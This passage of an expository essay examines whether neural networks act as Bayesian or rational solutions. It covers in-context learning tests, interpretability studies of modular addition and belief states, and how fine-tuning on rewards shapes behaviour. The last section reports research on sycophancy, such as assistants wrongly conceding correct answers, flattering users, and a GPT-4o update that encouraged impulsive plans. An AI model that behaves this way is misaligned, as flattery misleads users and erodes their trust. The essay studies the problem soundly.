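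The new predictions are better evidence. The formula predicts that the shift towards memorizing follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against *N*<sup>1−α</sup>, changing fastest near the crossover. It also predicts that the time of the crossover grows faster than the number of tasks. Experiments with urns agreed with these predictions, except that the last two crossovers came later than predicted. To look for crossovers with 256 and 512 urns, the researchers had to train for 2 million and 10 million steps, reducing the step size as training went on.

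The formula also conflicts with the claim by Raventós and colleagues that above their threshold, more training only brings a transformer closer to ridge regression. In the regression runs by Wurgaft and colleagues, transformers trained on 256 or 512 tasks were approaching both predictors, but approaching the memorizing one faster. Those runs ended after 100,000 steps, so it is an extrapolation to say that the transformers would eventually end up closer to the memorizing one.

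Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted β was smaller, which means a weaker penalty for complexity. This agrees with the finding by Raventós and colleagues that larger transformers need more tasks before they generalize. However, the formula does not predict how β depends on width. The researchers observed the pattern only after fitting β separately for each width.

The study has other limits, most of which Wurgaft and colleagues state themselves. They chose settings where two predictors account for nearly all of the behaviour, whereas earlier work on a different task found four. The formula doesn't cover the start of training, because it would give an untrained network the generalizing predictor's forecasts. Their transformers were tiny, and each layer was 64 units wide and had one attention head (the component that connects different parts of the input). They also tested the formula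 only on sequences from the training tasks.

The measure of complexity failed in three of the classification configurations. The compressed files for the two predictors were about the same size when there were few items to memorize, but the transformers had a strong bias toward memorizing. The researchers got a good fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five in those three cases, but they had no independent reason for choosing five. Copying a label from its input may be harder for a transformer than the length of a Python program suggests, but showing this would require a better measure of complexity.

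### A test that needs no prior

Nobody can calculate a memorizing or a generalizing predictor for a large language model, because nobody can list the tasks in its training text. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) avoids this problem with a test that a Bayesian predictor should pass whatever its prior.

Their test is for exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as draws from an urn. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that any predictor that treats data as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with some prior. Such a predictor must also have the martingale property, meaning it gives the same forecast for the next observation as for any later one. A model's forecast should therefore not change on average when it generates imaginary observations and adds them to its input, because they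 contain no new evidence.

The generalizing predictor for the urn passes this test. After three red balls in four draws, its forecast is 2/3. Suppose it now generates one imaginary draw. That draw is red with probability 2/3, in which case the next forecast is 5/7. Otherwise the next forecast is 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so the forecast hasn't moved. Now consider a faulty predictor that raises its forecast to 5/7 after a red ball but leaves it at 2/3 after any other. Its average forecast would rise from 0.67 to 0.70, and would keep rising as it generated more draws. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

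They give the example of a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it generates patients, the company could stop or continue the trial because of an artefact. The forecasts could also depend on which missing patient the model fills in first, even though the order of the patients carries no information.

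Falck and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In the simplest test, each model was given 50 random zeros and ones and generated more. When generating 25 new digits, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models failed more often when generating 100. On numbers from a bell curve, all the models they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian forecasts in other versions of the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

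Another check measured how uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. For a Bayesian predictor in these tests, four times as much data should roughly halve the spread of its estimates. The spread fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B were closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues concluded that their evidence falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in large language models is Bayesian.

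The failures on long sequences are the weakest part of their case. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is 22 per cent over 25 steps but 63 per cent over 100. Falck and colleagues make a similar calculation, so they kept the sequences short and removed outliers. The failures with numbers from a bell curve are harder to explain this way, because the models generated only half as many numbers as they had seen. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) also describes the drift as consistent, and random slips should not all shift the forecast in the same direction.

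A model can also fail the test because it predicts as if order matters. A forecaster who thinks the weather is turning drier can sensibly give rain a 60 per cent chance tomorrow and 30 per cent in a month. Strings of zeros and ones in web text often follow a pattern, so even an ideal predictor of web text might not treat them as draws from an urn. The test therefore shows that the models do not treat these data as exchangeable, which is enough to make them unsuitable for the drug company, but not that they are bad at predicting the text they were trained on.

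*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) uses a version of the test that does not assume exchangeability. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its input, and its expected forecast should stay the same. Neither the question nor the evidence changes, so an expected trend would not easily explain any drift.

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a predictor can also ignore the order of its input and still lack the martingale property. The 70/30 mixture in the urn example is such a predictor. Its forecast depends only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, but one more imaginary draw would raise that forecast on average from 0.823 to 0.826. A strict Bayesian would treat the four draws as evidence about which predictor to trust, change the weights to about 63/37 and forecast 0.81. Wurgaft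 and colleagues keep the weights fixed within a sequence, so their mixture is only approximately Bayesian.

Revising the mixture weights within a sequence matters little after four draws, but it would matter a great deal for a new urn. After 60 red balls in 100 draws, a strict Bayesian would give the memorizing predictor almost no weight and forecast 0.60, whereas the fixed mixture would still forecast 0.81. New urns would therefore be a good test of whether transformers revise the weights within a sequence.

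### What do the failures cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail exact tests of exchangeability, but they doubt that this is the right standard. Log loss depends only on a model's forecasts for the data in the order they arrive, so it does not penalize the model for forecasts that would have differed had the same data arrived in another order. They therefore propose measuring how much more loss a model has than a Bayesian predictor.

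For simple data this extra loss is small. After 256 random binary digits, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights lost 0.020 bits more per prediction than the Bayesian reference, and one with 14 billion weights lost 0.011 bits more. With four possible symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers first mixed 1 per cent of a uniform forecast into each model's output, which prevents very large losses. The smaller model's extra loss was larger when it continued noisy linear patterns. After 100 examples it was 0.13 bits with one input variable and 0.32 bits with two, although both figures had fallen steadily with more examples.

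But a model's extra loss can be small even when the order of the examples changes its forecasts a lot. Suppose that the ideal forecast is 0.7, and that a model gives 0.6 when the examples come in one order and 0.8 when they come in another. Its extra loss is only about 0.036 bits on average. That would hardly matter for compressing data, but a drug company would have good reason to object if shuffling the patient records raised a treatment's forecast success rate from 60 to 80 per cent. So the two papers disagree more about which use of the models should set the standard than about how the models behave.

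Low extra loss after hundreds of examples is also weak evidence that a network's predictions are specifically Bayesian. If 192 of 256 digits are ones, a predictor that repeats the observed frequency gives the next digit a 0.750 probability of being a one, and the Bayesian reference gives 0.749. The two differ clearly only when there are few examples. If the only digit so far is a one, the observed frequency is 1.000 and the Bayesian forecast is 0.750. Chlon and colleagues compared models with both predictors and found that they were closer to the Bayesian one, by the widest margin when there were few examples. This is useful, but it rules out only a crude alternative that treats anything it hasn't yet seen as impossible.

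*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats language models as only approximately Bayesian over long sequences. It tries to encourage generation that does not depend on order and to filter out generated data that departs from Bayesian behaviour. These corrections may make the models more useful for estimating uncertainty, but a model that needs them is not good evidence that next-token prediction alone produces an ideal Bayesian predictor.

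### Bayesian under which assumptions?

The mixed results may mean that Bayesian prediction depends on the training environment and is not inherent to transformers, as *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* suggests. A rational analysis should lead us to expect this. It also fits an experiment in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, in which Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) chose an environment to produce a particular Bayesian predictor.

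Their first case was a game in which a hidden program generates numbers from 1 to 100. Someone who sees 60, 80, 10 and 30 will probably expect 20 but not 53. An existing Bayesian model of the game has 5,084 hypotheses, such as "multiples of 10" or "all numbers from 50 to 60". Lake and colleagues used this model to generate 100,000 practice games and trained a transformer on them. They never gave the transformer the Bayesian model's posterior probabilities, but on 51 new sets of numbers its answers correlated at 0.997 with the Bayesian model's.

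Although the transformer imitated the Bayesian model almost perfectly, it was not a good model of people. Its answers correlated at 0.65 with human answers, about the same as the Bayesian model's 0.66. The Bayesian model differs from people when, for example, it gives a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6" after 66 and 78, a rule that most people miss. After further training on human answers, the transformer's correlation with them rose to 0.81. The same network could therefore follow the ideal closely or depart from it, depending on its training data.

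Wurgaft and colleagues similarly conclude that the dispute over in-context learning should be about the assumptions under which it is Bayesian, rather than whether it is. A transformer that resembles ridge regression is not optimal for the list of tasks it was trained on, but it is optimal for the distribution those tasks were drawn from. If the prior favours simple predictors, it can even be the best choice for a learner who has seen only the training tasks.

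In the small experiments, most of the claim survives the objection that researchers can call almost any behaviour Bayesian if they choose the assumptions afterwards. The training set-up determined both predictors, and the researchers adjusted neither to fit the transformers. The formula, with three fitted numbers, then had to account for eleven training runs, including some under conditions not used in the fitting. A transformer that memorized sooner when it had more urns to remember would have contradicted the formula.

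The claim rules out less where its assumptions had to be loosened. The factor of five for code size is the clearest case, because the researchers introduced it after seeing the misfit. The exponent α, a less obvious case, measures how much less a network learns from each example than a strict Bayesian would. Including it among the assumptions means that this departure from Bayesian learning can no longer count against the theory. The theory still predicts that networks which learn inefficiently and prefer simple solutions will otherwise divide their forecasts between the two predictors as a Bayesian would, and that prediction could have been wrong.

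For large language models there is much less to test because the predictors are unknown, so the martingale test is valuable despite its faults. A defender of the Bayesian account cannot explain away a failure by choosing a different prior over the contents of the urn, since an ideal predictor would pass under any such prior. They have to argue either that the model treats order as informative or that it only approximates the ideal. If the model treats the digits as patterned, clearly stating that they are random should reduce the drift. If it only approximates the ideal, we need to know how large an error the approximation allows before we look at the results.

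## Does knowing the problem reveal the algorithm inside the network?

Marr's advice was to start from the problem, which doesn't determine the algorithm but makes it easier to find.

### A computer chip as a test animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far researchers can get with data alone. They applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's results against how the chip works. They also had better data than any neuroscientist, because a simulation gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up the chip, while it started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

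Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording used the same method on the chip, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether the chip still produced the first picture of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that aren't specific to any game, but a naive researcher might conclude from these results that some are *Donkey Kong* transistors.

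The other methods also found patterns that explained little. Some transistors switched more often after pixels of a certain brightness, much as cells in the visual cortex respond more strongly to certain stimuli, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation. A statistical summary of all the activity did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the design, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip runs a program.

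Jonas and Kording write that better theories would have helped, because if they had known the chip has adders, they could have searched for them. This supports Marr's advice, although they also wanted experiments that isolate a single operation and better ways of analysing data. But the word "adder" describes what a circuit does, not how it does it. As they point out, many engineering students know several ways to build a circuit for the same function.

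### Addition by rotation

Trained networks can also solve the same problem in several ways. The best-studied example is modular addition, where the numbers start again after the highest one, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. One way to compute this is to add angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

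In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add on a dial numbered from 0 to 112. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got nearly all the others right. They then worked out its procedure from its weights and its activations, the numbers that its units pass on.

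The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. It combines the coordinates of two such points using formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*wa* + *wb*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

For 9 and 5 on the 12-hour clock, the coordinates are (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the coordinates of 60 degrees. The network can therefore add angles by multiplying coordinates.

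It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest for the right answer. One circle isn't enough for 113 numbers, because the runner-up scores 0.998 when the right answer scores 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, each with the numbers in a different order. For example, an answer that is 8 too high lies right next to the correct one on the circle where consecutive numbers are 14 places apart, but on the far side of two of the other circles. If all five circles had equal weight, that answer would score about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

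Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses the circles found in its weights. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output raised the loss sharply, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

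The same network used a different procedure earlier in training. After about 1,400 passes through the training data, it had memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotation procedure was forming inside it, but its loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or the unseen ones. The switch also depended on weight decay, which pushes all the weights towards zero during training and has nothing to do with arithmetic. In these experiments, networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure never made the switch.

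### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks trained on modular addition do not all add angles. They compared two small transformers on a dial with 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much it draws on each part of its input. The other had attention fixed to weight every part equally. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. The first added angles, while the second used a procedure nobody had described before. Zhong and colleagues call these the clock and pizza procedures.

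The pizza procedure first averages the two points to get their midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, and the midpoint of 12 and 2 in the direction of 1. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line between 1 and 7. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is closest to, like working out which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

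In the simplest version, a network takes the midpoint's coordinates (*x*, *y*) and computes two new ones:

|*x*| − |*y*| and (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2

For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25). The new coordinates, 0.18 and 0.35, point to about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is 2. This calculation needs only absolute values, which the network's units can easily compute. The clock procedure needs multiplication, and the network relies on attention for that.

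The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, but the sums are different. A dial with 59 numbers has no exact opposites, but some pairs come close, so the network combines several circles.

This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the procedures apart. The pizza procedure multiplies the score for the right answer by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so the score depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is not true of the clock procedure. On a scale from 0 (complete dependence on distance) to 1 (none), the fixed-attention network measured 0.17 and the ordinary-attention network 0.85. When the researchers left only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent overall and to zero at certain distances.

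They also calculated how the score would change if either input's representation moved slightly. Moving either input has the same effect if the network averages them, but generally not if it multiplies them. The two effects were 99 per cent similar with fixed attention and 33 per cent similar with ordinary attention.

Both networks had the same task, so the task can't explain why their procedures differed. The architecture explains some of the difference. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks mostly used the pizza procedure when attention was weak and the clock when it was strong. A theorist who included the limits of the architecture in a rational analysis might have predicted this, but only if they had already thought of the pizza procedure.

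Most of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description neatly. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

Whether clocks and pizzas count as different algorithms depends on how detailed a description we use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric formulas in a very different kind of network, one that generates images. So the problem seems to favour a family of solutions. But a description general enough to cover that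 family would not predict that one network has trouble with opposite numbers and another doesn't.

### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition from text, and their methods look even less like a textbook's. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The paper finds two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together these determine the answer, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. If the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95.

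When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Next-token prediction explains this description better than it explains the addition. People have written many explanations of carrying, so a model trained on their text should describe carrying no matter how it adds. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the algorithm it uses.

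In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied several other language models and found units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. Each unit makes the answers that fit its pattern more probable, and the model gets the right answer because many units make that answer more probable at once. Disabling the units that respond to a particular problem made the models less accurate on it. The researchers call this method a "bag of heuristics". The training objective rewards correct digits however the model gets them, so a theorist who cited it afterwards to explain the heuristics could have explained carrying the same way.

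### Predicting what is inside a network

In all these cases, researchers found the procedure by looking inside the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) instead started from the prediction problem. They used it to calculate what pattern a network's activations should form, and then looked for that pattern.

They studied sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which are always in one of several hidden states. At each step, the model produces a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities that depend on the current state. One of their examples has three states. S0 always produces a 0 and leads to S1, which always produces a 1 and leads to SR. SR produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and leads back to S0.

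Suppose an observer knows these rules but not where the sequence started. At first each state has a probability of 1/3. If a 1 appears, it came from S1 or SR, and S1 is twice as likely because it always produces a 1. The process is therefore now in SR with probability 2/3 and in S0 with probability 1/3. Repeating this calculation gives the following table:

| Symbols so far | S0 | S1 | SR | Next symbol is 1 | Symbol after that is 1 |
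|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Shai and colleagues call each set of state probabilities a belief state. Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. The last two rows of the table have the same forecast for the next symbol but very different forecasts for the one after it. A network that kept only its forecast for the next symbol would lose information it needs later. Shai and colleagues therefore predicted that a network trained on next-token prediction would represent the whole belief state.

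They tested this on a more complicated process with three states and three symbols, whose belief states form an intricate fractal in the triangle. After training a transformer on its sequences, they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer at each position. They then used linear regression to look for a rule of this form:

probability of a state ≈ weighted sum of the 64 numbers + a constant

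The rule has separate weights for each state, but uses the same weights for every sequence. If such a rule works, the activations contain the belief state in a form that is easy to read. The rule worked, and the points it produced closely matched the fractal.

A regression that combines 64 numbers might produce a fractal from almost anything, so Shai and colleagues ran checks. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the points all collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

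Another process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-symbol forecast. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). But this pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers. They also cite later work that found belief states in recurrent networks.

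This is the best case for working from the top down, because few people would have guessed the fractal without calculating it. But only part of the prediction follows from the problem. An ideal recurrent network provably must keep all the information about the past that helps predict the future, but the theorem's implications are less clear for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols. The problem doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states either, since Rick Goldstein hand-set the weights of a transformer that solves the 36-state process perfectly without one.

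Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule. The processes they studied had at most five hidden states, whereas a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than a language model's activations. A language model could therefore hold only a compressed version.

### What follows from the problem

A computational-level theory specifies the correct outputs, and therefore which inputs a successful network has to tell apart. This can rule out some procedures. For example, a pizza procedure with a single circle can't solve addition on a 12-hour dial, because it treats 3 + 9 and 4 + 10 alike.

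The theory only suggests how a network might represent those differences. Circles are a natural choice for numbers that repeat, as belief states are for predicting a hidden process. But Zhong and colleagues found accurate networks without circles, and Goldstein built an accurate predictor without linear belief states.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out which procedure it uses, because a network can contain information that it hardly uses. The pizza network of Zhong and colleagues had three additional circles clearly visible in its representations of the inputs. These circles looked as if they should help with nearly opposite numbers, but they contributed little to the network's answers and gave an accuracy of only 17 per cent on their own. A regression could have found the circles, but it would not have shown how little they contributed.

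### Can interventions single out one algorithm?

Even interventions may fail to rule out all but one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of identifiability. They trained tiny networks on XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". One of their networks had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every part.

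They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85. On average, they could interpret each circuit's units as logical operations in about 536 consistent ways.

They then started from the algorithm, as a top-down theorist would. Suppose certain units hold the intermediate result "A or B". If a researcher copies their activations from a run on the inputs (1, 0) into a run on (0, 0), the output should change from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, but found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every test of this kind, including some for each algorithm.

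As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond four operations did not reduce it further. Preferring simpler circuits did not narrow the interpretations to one either.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise), which leaves few inputs on which two explanations could disagree. The dial with 113 numbers has 12,769 pairs, and the clock and pizza procedures make different predictions for many of them. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, so more varied inputs may not be enough to single out one explanation.

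How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that lets us reliably predict or control a network is enough if that is the only goal, but a claim that the network computes "A or B" needs evidence against the alternatives. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### Starting from the algorithm

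In *The Algorithmic Level Is the Bridge Between Computation and Brain*, the psychologist Bradley Love (2015) takes a more radical view of how to study people, proposing to start from the algorithmic level and work outwards. He thinks computational-level theories are too loosely constrained to build on, because a theorist whose account fails can revise the assumed goal or environment until the account fits the data. An algorithmic theory specifies representations and processes, which researchers can compare with choices, reaction times and brain activity. They can also compare the algorithm with an ideal solution and try to explain any differences.

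Love describes a case from research on how people learn categories. One model stores individual examples, and another stores their average. Psychologists had argued about the two for decades because both fitted people's choices well in a classic experiment. Mack, Preston and Love compared each model's internal states with brain activity during the task, and found that the model that stores examples matched better.

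Love also criticises attempts to derive algorithms by starting with an ideal Bayesian solution and limiting its capacity. He argues that people fall short of the ideal for many other reasons, and that how closely someone approximates it is unlikely to explain effects such as those of ageing or brain injury.

His complaint about adjustable goals is weaker for networks, because their training objective is recorded, but his method suits them well. Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm because both were explicit and they made different predictions. This method requires candidate algorithms, and the problem is a useful source of them. Nanda and colleagues found waves in their network's weights, which are much easier to interpret when one knows that the task involves numbers on a dial. The fractal would have been even harder to recognise among 64 columns of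 activations if Shai and colleagues had not first calculated it from the prediction problem.

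## What problem does a model solve after several kinds of training?

Developers train a modern assistant first to predict the next token, and then to imitate good answers, earn high ratings and solve tasks. A rational analysis has to start from a goal, and it isn't obvious which of these to use for the finished model.

### Four objectives in sequence

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model trained to predict text and trains it to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it.

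These objectives can favour different replies to the same message. Suppose a user believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a quiz question about it.

| Stage | What training rewards | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Matching the frequencies in ordinary text | Whatever usually follows such a message, sometimes including the mistake |
| Imitation | Matching the frequencies in chosen answers | What the writers of those answers would say |
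| Ratings | A response that people or other models rate highly | Whichever reply the raters like best |
| Solved tasks | An answer that passes a check | "Canberra" |

In Anderson's terms, imitation changes the environment but not the goal, because the model still predicts tokens under log loss. Rewarding the model for high ratings or solved tasks changes the goal. A model trained under log loss does best by reproducing the variety in its data, whereas one that only maximises reward does best by giving the top-scoring response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Researchers have seen milder forms of it in translation, summarisation and code generation, where models trained on reward became less fluent and more repetitive.

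### Reward with a penalty for drift

The usual remedy is to penalise the model for drifting from its earlier self. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, earlier model)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of excess loss from the discussion of next-token prediction, and β is the strength of the penalty. For this case we know exactly what the best model does. The probability it gives to each response is

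new probability = earlier probability × e<sup>reward/β</sup> / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it in work on AI agents. The objective can be rewritten as β ln *Z* minus β times the divergence of the new model from this reweighted distribution. The first term doesn't depend on the new model, and the second is zero only if the two match.

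Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and flattery earns one point of reward while other answers earn none. If β is 1, the best share of flattering answers is

0.2e / (0.2e + 0.8) ≈ 0.40

At this share, the average reward minus the penalty is about 0.30, compared with 0.20 if the model stayed as it was and −0.61 if it always flattered. Lowering β to 0.5 reduces the penalty for drifting, and the best share rises to about 65 per cent.

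Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating. The earlier model is the prior, the factor e<sup>reward/β</sup> serves as the evidence, and the new model is the posterior. On this reading, a model trained on text and then on reward solves a single combined problem: producing text that is probable under the earlier model and also earns a high reward. Both objectives count, and β sets their relative weight.

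As with text prediction, the answer holds only if the network can represent the optimum and training finds it. The penalty may also have less effect than you would expect from the formula. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has drifted a certain distance.

### Is flattery an optimum of human ratings?

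Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth, is the best-studied behaviour that ratings may produce. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and a wrong suggestion from the user lowered their accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

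To find out whether raters reward this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from which crowdworkers had already picked the better one. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the results to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed a response's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful responses were also more likely to be picked.

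Raters cannot reward an answer for being true if they don't recognise that it is true. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and tested the preference model behind Claude 2, a separate network that scores responses and was trained partly on human choices. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

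A slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Developers commonly turn comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two responses equals the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. If flattering answers win 55 per cent of comparisons, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β, the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, is 1, training on this reward would raise the share of flattering answers from 20 per cent to only 23 per cent. If β is 0.1, the share would rise to 65 per cent. So we cannot tell from the ratings alone how sycophantic a model will become.

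The average reward may not even predict the direction of the change. Suppose that every correction earns 0 points, while 90 per cent of flattering answers earn −0.5 and a persuasive 10 per cent earn 3. Flattery earns less on average, at −0.15. With β at 10, flattery's share of answers falls very slightly from 20 per cent. With β at 1, the persuasive answers gain so much weight that flattery rises to 39 per cent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in general, sycophancy increases when the average of e<sup>reward/β</sup> is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. Comparing ordinary averages is reliable only when the pressure from reward is weak.

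Shapira and colleagues also measured rewards directly, using factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others. This partly follows from the method, since picking the highest-scoring answer tends to favour whichever group scores higher. The check is still useful because they had measured the average rewards on answers from a different model.

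The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, as one would expect if training had made the model good at winning users' approval. But OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

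Later measurements suggest that the problem continued after that update. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with people responding to the same requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more. Stanford (2026) gives 49 per cent for the published version of the study. A chart in The Decoder shows a human rate of 39 per cent and model rates 38 to 55 percentage points higher, so the 49 is probably in percentage points too, which is a much larger gap than a 49 per cent relative increase. Participants in the study rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

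Anthropic reports low scores for its recent models in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026). Its automated audit gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 1.77 and Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The audit measures unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology, so its scores are not comparable with the rates in the advice study.

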